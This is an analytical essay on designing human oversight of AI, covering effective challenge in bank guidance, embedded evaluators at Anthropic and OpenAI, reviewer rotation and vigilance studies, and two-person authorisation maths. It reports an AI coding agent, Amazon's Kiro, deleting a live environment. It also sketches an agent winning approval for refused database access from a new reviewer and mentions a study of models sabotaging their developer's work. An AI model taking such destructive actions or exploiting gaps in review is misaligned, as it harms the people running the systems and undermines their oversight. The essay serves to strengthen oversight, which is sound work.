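Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get problems fixed. The regulators said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch date has the wrong incentives, however competent she is. A junior validator may find a serious fault but lack the influence to get it fixed.

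The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but bases it on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives are now covered elsewhere in the text, as a possible conflict of interest between a model's developers and its validators. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model earlier if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

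The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that its guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that the 2011 version stated no such threshold.

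The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. They planned to request information about how banks use it. For now, a bank whose language model drafts loan decisions can borrow the principle of effective challenge but must work out how to apply it. The guidance is based on supervisory experience and industry comments, and includes no estimate of how many model errors effective challenge prevents.

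### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to invite challengers from outside. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

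After a series of incidents with AI agents that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI had already tried a limited version with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes that pilot, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* covers the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal:

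| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One person each for three weeks, accompanied on site, with access to code, documents and some staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people, with access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information |
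| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, records and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

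Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators the most freedom. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

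OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators cannot access the company's internal chat system and can speak only to certain people. He adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the examination covers less than METR proposed.

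An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Before METR started work at Anthropic, the company had named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid some of this pressure if they raise money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* page reports funding commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's permission to return, so it has a reason to avoid offending the company.

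Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

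Good access doesn't guarantee good answers either. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are of much use for understanding a model outside the test settings.

The terms the companies have announced cover access and publication, and none gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or block a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while an evaluator at an AI company can publish a critical report and hope that customers, employees or politicians respond, possibly after the model has been released. Even when a company accepts a finding, it may not reliably fix the problem. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said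 it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is a challenger that can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, finds this encouraging but points out that little is known about when and why the committee acted. The committee has influence that outside evaluators lack, but it is part of the company. If evaluators reported serious findings directly to the committee, they would at least reach the people who can delay the model.

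An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In September, the largest US developers also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to use an outside auditor or evaluator.

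## Rotation of reviewers

Besides bringing in a challenger who isn't used to the AI's work, an organisation can try to keep its regular reviewers fresh by rotating them. In short rotation, a reviewer takes a break or changes task after minutes or hours, because her attention may fade. In alternation, she works part of the time without the AI to maintain the habit and skill of checking. In reassignment, she moves to another team or system after months or years, before she grows too close to the people or too used to their mistakes. These practices address different problems, so one can't replace another. For example, a bank that moves its reviewers to a new team every two years still has to deal with fading attention at the end of a long shift.

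### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They did worse after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of studies have followed, but Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted only four that had looked for it in real work.

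Some duty limits are stricter than Mackworth's. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, airport staff who screen cabin bags should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least ten minutes not reviewing them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from vigilance research.

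Airports can measure how many threats screeners miss because their software inserts images of weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of some bags. Meuter and Lacherez used such data in 2016 and found no general decline in detection over 30 minutes. But when screeners had to handle more than 5.4 X-ray images a minute, they missed 6 percent of the threats at first, 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30.

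Buser and her colleagues ran a four-month trial at an international airport, randomly assigning screeners to watches of about 20 minutes or of up to an hour. They analysed the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Average detection was 85.7 percent with short watches and 85.5 percent with long ones. During long watches, detection fell over time only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15 percent of the images. The researchers suggest that airports could allow watches of 30 to 40 minutes.

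However, the screeners on long watches could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. They also worked in a separate room, away from the noise of the checkpoint. The experiment so far as it goes supports letting people decide when to stop more than it supports a compulsory hour. Differences between individual screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in detection as time on watch, workload, time of day and date combined. An organisation might gain more by choosing its reviewers well than by adjusting their timetable.

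Experts who read mammograms seem to stay accurate even longer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 of them on more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which take most readers more than two hours. Readers sped up from 74 seconds a case to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7 percent to 3.2. Nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms. The readers chose their own breaks, so those who kept going may have been those who still felt alert, although readers sped up and recalled fewer women in both short and long sessions.

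An earlier Norwegian study found a similar change. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists made about ten fewer false recalls per 1,000 women, but they also found about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000. If a break had reversed both changes, they would have found one more cancer for every 50 more women recalled needlessly. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues think readers in both countries had become less willing to raise the alarm but were still as able to see a cancer. If so, a break would work partly by making readers more willing to recall women.

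AI reviewers may change in the same way. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught far fewer of the commands. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of code review, found signs of habituation in reviewers' behaviour but not in their language. Their approval rate followed a straight-line trend, so there was no obvious point at which a manager should have rotated them.

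The right limit on how long a reviewer works without a break probably depends on whether the work waits for her. The signal in Mackworth's clock test was a brief jump of the hand, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the doctor has finished with it. An approval prompt also waits, so a reviewer who sets her own pace may not need a fixed limit. The case for short stints is stronger for someone who watches an agent work and must interrupt it before it does damage, because her task is more like a radar operator's. These differences may explain why *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of controllers' schedules, finds the research on how long people can work without a break apparently contradictory.

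### Working without the AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and argue that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight requires. They propose that organisations enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves. They add that a scheduled rotation has the advantage of happening even when the reviewer is too tired to notice that she needs it. They did not test the argument or the proposals.

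*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the experiment nearest to reviewer rotation. Participants worked on a flight simulation in three half-hour sessions. They kept a target on track and managed the fuel by hand, while automation looked after the engines and they had to notice when it failed. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. Others had to take over only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

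Returning the task only to people who have been monitoring poorly lets those who are still paying attention keep a useful aid. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, where missing seeded errors would trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. But participants in the engine-task experiment had only about 40 more minutes with the automation after their manual spell, so it didn't test whether the benefit lasts for days. They could also take over the engine task immediately, whereas few people who review an AI's legal research could take over that research as quickly.

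Reviewers are also less accurate while they work unaided. In Skitka's flight experiment, students without the aid gave five fewer correct responses per 100 events. If a reviewer who performed like these students handled a tenth of all events unaided, overall accuracy would drop by about half a percentage point. To make up for this, the reviewer would have to catch about 52 percent of the aid's failures the rest of the time, up from 47 percent. That seems achievable, but Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. An aid that failed less often would leave fewer chances to make up the loss.

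People who rely on AI may also lose the skill of doing the task without it. Evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began to use it routinely. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it.

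This observational study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the raw difference.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

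| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The data for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors, so perhaps they had never relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they were still learning during the trial, and ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

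Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

If that is right, it counts against alternation, because the Polish doctors were in effect alternating. They used AI for some patients and not for others, and their unassisted detection still seems to have fallen. A block of several weeks without AI might protect skill better than a few scattered unassisted cases. But nobody compared the Polish doctors with colleagues who used AI for every patient, who might have lost more skill. Both studies also measured how well doctors find growths alone, which is not quite the same as how well they notice what the AI has missed.

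### Moving people between teams and systems

The longest experience with reassignment is in auditing. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them, and they may work with the same managers for years. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. The United States lets a company keep its audit firm but requires the partners in charge of the audit to change after five years.

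New auditors start out knowing less about the client. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraudulent financial reporting by American companies was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and they found no evidence that it became more likely after many years. Companies that change auditors by choice may have something to hide, which could explain part of the early fraud. Italy is a better test because it has long required listed companies to change auditors. Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the quality of Italian companies' audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years.

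Changing only the audit partner, not the whole firm, looks more promising. In 2014 Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China and found that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may see things the old one had stopped noticing, and the departing partner knows that someone else will soon review his work. The firm also keeps its files and the rest of its team, so it loses less knowledge of the client.

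One of the main reasons for rotating auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. A person who reviews an AI's work isn't paid by the AI, so this reason applies only indirectly, if she reports to the manager who wants the system in use or sits among the engineers who built it. The risk of becoming too familiar with the work applies more directly. A reviewer who has seen an AI leave out the same exclusion clause from 200 insurance summaries may come to think the omission is house style, while a newcomer may ask about it on her first day. But the experienced reviewer may also know that the system confuses two policies with similar names, which the newcomer will have to discover for herself.

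Rotating reviewers does little to correct shared habits if everyone in the pool learned the job from the same person. If two reviewers both skip the appendices, for example, the appendices will still go unread after they swap. To correct such habits, the organisation needs a reviewer from another department, who will usually know even less about the system than someone rotated in from the pool.

### What a handover costs

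Every change of reviewer also creates a handover, and the new reviewer may never learn something the previous one knew. In a study that Amy Starmer and colleagues published in 2014, nine hospitals trained junior doctors on children's wards to give information in a fixed order when handing over patients. The departing doctor gave the severity of the illness, a summary, a list of things to do and a plan for what might go wrong, and the arriving doctor repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. This suggests that poor handovers had been causing a good share of the errors, although the study compared the periods before and after the training without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

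An incomplete handover between reviewers can let an AI agent get approval for something it was already refused. Suppose an agent asks in the morning for access to the customer database, and the reviewer refuses because the task doesn't need it. In the afternoon the agent asks again, and a new reviewer sees a reasonable request with no history and approves it. Listing earlier refusals in the approval prompt would prevent this with little extra work.

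A simple model shows how to weigh fresh attention against the cost of a handover. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of mistakes when she is fresh and up to date, and that this falls by ten percentage points for every hour on watch. For the first ten minutes after taking over, she catches 30 points fewer because she is still finding out what the agent is doing. These figures are invented. Over a watch of *T* hours, her average catch rate in percent is then

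90 − 5*T* − 5/*T*.

The second term is the loss from fading attention, and the third is the loss from the handover, spread over the watch. The best watch is one hour, which averages 80 percent. Watches of 20 minutes and three hours both average about 73 percent, because the reviewer spends half of the short watch catching up and is tired by the end of the long one. If a better handover halved the loss at the start, the best watch would shorten to about 42 minutes and the average would rise to 83 percent.

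The model may explain why a 20-minute limit can work for airport baggage screeners. Each bag is a separate case, so a new screener has almost nothing to catch up on. Someone taking over the review of an agent halfway through a six-hour migration of a company's records would have far more to catch up on, so it may be better to keep one reviewer for longer and pause the agent while she takes breaks. Where attention doesn't fade, as seems to be true of English mammogram readers, changing reviewers adds catch-up work without any benefit.

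### A trial that would settle the matter

No published trial appears to have compared rotating AI reviewers with keeping the same ones. The case for rotation relies on evidence from airport screening, medicine, auditing and one flight simulation.

An insurance company with two similar AI systems for assessing claims could run such a trial. It would divide its reviewers at random into four groups for six months:

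| Group | Working rule |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | One system, always with the AI's advice |
| Short rotation | Ten minutes of other work after every 30 minutes of review |
| Alternation | One week in every five without the AI's advice |
| Reassignment | A swap between the two systems every two months |

Half the reviewers in each group would start on each system, so that a difference between the systems would not be mistaken for an effect of rotation. All groups would have to review the same number of claims at about the same speed. If the short-rotation group rushed to make up for its breaks, the airport studies suggest that the rushing alone would make it miss more.

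The main outcome would be the share of seeded errors that reviewers accept with the AI's advice. The company would also record how many correct recommendations they reject, since the mammogram studies suggest that a rested reviewer may simply raise more alarms. Testing reviewers without AI at the beginning and the end would show whether anyone's own skill had changed.

Suppose reviewers under the usual practice accept 60 percent of the seeded errors, and the company would adopt a rule that cut this to 50 percent. Because some reviewers are better than others, errors seen by the same reviewer are not independent tests, and the trial needs more of them than the 385 or so per group that would otherwise give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, differences between screeners accounted for about a tenth of the variation in detection. With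 that much variation and 20 seeded errors for each reviewer, a group needs about 1,100 errors, or 56 people, so four groups need about 224 reviewers. Few companies have that many people on one kind of task, so several might have to run the trial together.

The trial should report the results for reassignment by time since the last swap. Reviewers might notice more in their first week on a system but also make more mistakes because they don't know the system, and a six-month average could hide both effects. The Polish decline in unassisted detection appeared within three months, so a six-month trial should be long enough to find a decline that fast, but it would miss one that takes years.

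## Two-person authorisation: rules, designs and the chance of a joint miss

Rotation changes who reviews an AI's work, but each decision still depends on one person. Two-person authorisation adds a second approver. Organisations use it to stop anyone from acting alone and to catch honest mistakes. AI oversight needs it mostly to catch mistakes, but the best-known examples come from organisations that guard against theft and sabotage.

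### Stopping one person and catching mistakes

The US armed forces do not let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. A saboteur could therefore succeed only if everyone else present helped or failed to notice.

Strict custody rules did not prevent an honest mistake in August 2007, when a bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. The crews thought the warheads were dummies. An Air Force investigation found that several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the error, or had done them poorly. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed.

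NIST, the US standards agency, includes dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls for computer systems. The stated purpose of the general control is to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve to make collusion harder, which is a different reason from preventing tiredness or familiarity. The catalogue also has separate versions of the control for changing a system, deleting backups and wiping storage media, all of which an AI agent might do by mistake.

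NIST warns about using the two-person rule where protecting the public or the environment requires an immediate response. For an AI agent, a sensible arrangement is to require two people to start a dangerous action but let either of them stop it.

A two-person rule can work against malicious insiders without catching many mistakes, because much of its effect on insiders is deterrence. A clerk who wants to steal £50,000 may decide not to risk it because her colleague might read the payment form. Deterrence doesn't stop her from misreading an invoice, because she doesn't know she has made a mistake. The error then reaches her colleague, who can stop it only if he is paying attention.

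The two purposes also need different tests. An organisation can test whether one person can act alone by attempting the action with a single approval and seeing if the software refuses. To test whether pairs catch mistakes, it has to plant errors and see whether the pairs find them. A log with two names beside every payment shows that nobody acted alone, but not whether the pairs catch mistakes.

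AI companies use two-person authorisation to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under two-party authorisation, an outsider who steals one employee's password still needs a second person's approval.

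That month, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard these controls were meant to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated or state-controlled insiders. Two-party authorisation may still hinder them, but the company did not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

Requests for access to weights are also easier to judge than most AI output. The approver has to decide whether a colleague needs a file, whereas someone approving an AI's 40-page credit analysis has to decide whether the analysis is right. A good record in protecting weights would therefore be weak evidence of how well pairs judge such analyses.

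### Three ways to arrange two approvals

In simultaneous approval, both people are present and each performs part of the action. Two officers launch a US land-based nuclear missile by turning switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Two engineers could review an agent's plan to delete a database together, then each enter a code. They can ask each other questions, but each also hears the other's opinion before deciding, and a junior engineer may defer to a senior one. It is also hard to get two people together 50 times a day.

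Payments usually go through a maker, who enters the payee and the amount, and a checker, who releases the money. This is a form of separation of duties, which STIG Viewer's copy of the NIST catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion. The checker can work at a different time from the maker and often needs only a few minutes. But she sees a payment that a colleague has already accepted, so she has the same reason to stay close to the existing answer as a reviewer who sees an AI's advice first.

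An AI can also reduce the number of people who review a payment without anyone changing the rule. If the AI enters the payment and a clerk releases it, there is still a maker and a checker, but only one person has looked at the invoice. A company that still wants two people to look at each invoice needs two human checkers for payments the AI prepares.

Two blind reviews with arbitration are the most expensive arrangement. Each reviewer judges the original case without seeing the other's answer, and a third person settles disagreements. Breast screening in England roughly follows this design, with two readers for each mammogram and a third reader or a panel to resolve disagreements, although in some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Blind review prevents copying, but if both reviewers make the same mistake, the case never reaches the arbitrator.

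### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses an error, and suppose it is the same for both. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is *m*². Usually the misses are related, because an error that fools one person is more likely to fool another. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same errors. The chance of a joint miss is then

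*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The term *m*(1 − *m*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *m*. Multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is how much the chance of a joint miss exceeds what it would be if the reviewers' misses were independent. When ρ is 1, the chance of a joint miss is *m*, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 30 percent of errors. The table shows what happens when a second reviewer joins her, with invented but plausible values:

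| | Each person's miss rate | ρ | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | – | 30% | – |
| Two, independent | 30% | 0 | 9% | 70% |
| Two, related misses | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| Two, related misses and less effort | 40% | 0.5 | 28% | 30% |

An organisation that multiplied 0.3 by 0.3 would expect the second reviewer to eliminate 21 of every 30 misses. With a correlation of 0.5, she eliminates 10.5. If sharing the responsibility also leads both people to make less effort, so that each misses 40 percent, she eliminates only two of the 30 misses that one reviewer working alone would make.

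With ρ at 0.5, the advantage disappears once each person's miss rate reaches about 42 percent. Above that rate, the pair lets through more errors than one reviewer who knew that nobody else would check. This can happen only if the first reviewer becomes less careful. If she still misses 30 percent of errors, the joint miss rate can't exceed 30 percent, even if her colleague approves everything unread.

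Two reviewers also can't make up for very poor attention. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people approved about 86 percent of the dangerous ones. Two such people would both approve about 75 percent if their misses were independent, and about 80 percent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

A second approver also increases wrongful rejections, because either person can block a correct recommendation. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Each reviewer misses 30 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 30 of the 950 right ones, and the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is 0.5 in both cases. In the last row of the next table, an arbitrator settles disagreements and is wrong about one in five of them.

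| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15 | 30 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 10 | 45 |
| Two blind reviews with arbitration | 12 | 21 |

Compared with one reviewer, requiring both approvals prevents about five bad acceptances and adds about 15 wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least roughly three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, even before counting the second person's time. Requiring both approvals is therefore reasonable for deleting backups but not for routine refunds.

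Arbitration lets through fewer errors than a single reviewer and rejects fewer correct recommendations, because the arbitrator approves many that only one of the two reviewers rejected. It lets through slightly more errors than requiring both approvals, since the arbitrator sometimes sides with the reviewer who missed the problem. The arbitrator would see about 40 of the 1,000 cases, so most of the extra work comes from having two people review everything. An arbitrator who usually sided with the AI would remove much of the benefit.

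### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious and each reviewer misses 5 percent of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 55 percent. Each reviewer then misses 30 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, both will miss about 15 percent of all errors, compared with 9 percent if their misses were fully independent. The correlation is about 0.3, and blind review can't remove it because it arises from some errors being harder to spot than others.

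The AI's output can make two reviewers' misses more correlated. Suppose two lawyers approve contracts from an AI's summaries, and 20 of every 100 errors are omissions that nobody could detect without opening the contract. Each lawyer misses all 20, plus ten of the other 80, for a total of 30. If those ten are independent, only one or two of the 80 get past both lawyers, for a total of about 21 errors. A third lawyer who read only the summary would hardly help, because no number of such lawyers could catch the 20 omissions. Having one lawyer read the contract before seeing the summary would probably help more.

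The two reviewers can also divide the work. Suppose one checks only the figures, the other checks only the wording, and errors are equally common in both. If each catches 90 percent of the errors in their own half and none in the other, each misses 55 percent of all errors, but together they miss only 10 percent. The correlation in the formula is then strongly negative. Dividing the work catches more errors than having both people skim everything, as long as the narrower task makes them more careful. But only one person checks each fact, so a dishonest reviewer could approve a false figure alone.

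Social loafing, which means people making less effort when they share responsibility for a task, affects *m* rather than ρ. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could, alone or with others. Blindfolds and headphones kept participants from knowing who else was shouting. Participants made 82 percent as much noise as they did alone when they wrongly believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74 percent as much when they wrongly believed five others were.

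Shouting takes no judgement and shouting too quietly harms nobody, so the percentages don't carry over to reviewing AI, but the reason for the lower effort might. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will catch 70 percent of errors can tell herself that seven of every ten she finds would have been caught without her. If she has other work, checking less may seem like a sensible use of her time. Her colleague can reason the same way about her, and then each checks less carefully than the other assumes.

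The AI may seem like a third reviewer. A reviewer who thinks the AI has already checked the figures, and that another person will check them after her, has two reasons to skip checking them herself.

People tend to loaf less when others can evaluate their individual contribution, as Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found in a 1993 review of 78 studies. A two-person system should therefore record each reviewer's decision and reasons separately, before either sees the other's. If the log contains only a joint approval, nobody can tell who examined the case. Individual records also let an organisation estimate ρ, the correlation between the reviewers' misses. If two reviewers each miss 60 of 200 seeded errors, and 39 of those errors are the same, ρ is 0.5.

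### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, an organisation may not act on an identification by such a system until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

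The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The Commission's examples include comparing faces from a stadium's security cameras with a database after an incident, and searching a broadcaster's archive for public figures. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count. Neither does a camera that people must step in front of to enter a stadium, because they take an active part.

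The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

The Act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, eases the duty by allowing the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. Such a log would prove that two people confirmed the match, but not that either looked closely at the faces.

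"Separately verified" rules out a single joint confirmation, but the article doesn't require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. It also doesn't require either person to compare the faces before seeing the system's proposed match. Two security guards could therefore look at the same pair of photographs, with the same high similarity score, and make the same mistake. An organisation that wants more independent checks could hide the score and have each guard choose from several faces, including the system's match.

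The organisation can't act on an identification unless two people confirm it, so a disagreement favours the person who might otherwise be wrongly accused. The check applies only to identifications the system makes, so it doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone.

The same article requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness can help a little, as it did in Skitka's crew experiment, but a two-person check at least requires a second person to confirm a decision before anyone acts on it.

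No one has experience with the requirement yet because lawmakers postponed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

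### Amazon's Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon cloud system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes. Kiro had decided to delete the environment it was working on and recreate it. This account comes from The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on four unnamed people.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on its cloud services, in one of 39 geographic regions. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson gave Reuters the same explanation,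 which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported as "user error".

According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent was the one that did. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can let it go ahead. Amazon's explanation identifies the safeguard that failed, but it doesn't show that an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment.

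Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes. In this incident, it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had given the operator more access than expected. These details matter most for two-person authorisation but have the weakest source, an aggregator's extract from a news report. If they are correct, the agent could make the change without two reviewers, so the incident is no evidence about whether reviewers would have noticed the problem.

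Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This review helps more if a colleague must approve each risky change, because she then has a chance to object to the deletion itself. If she approves only the access, an agent could take hundreds of actions afterwards without another check.

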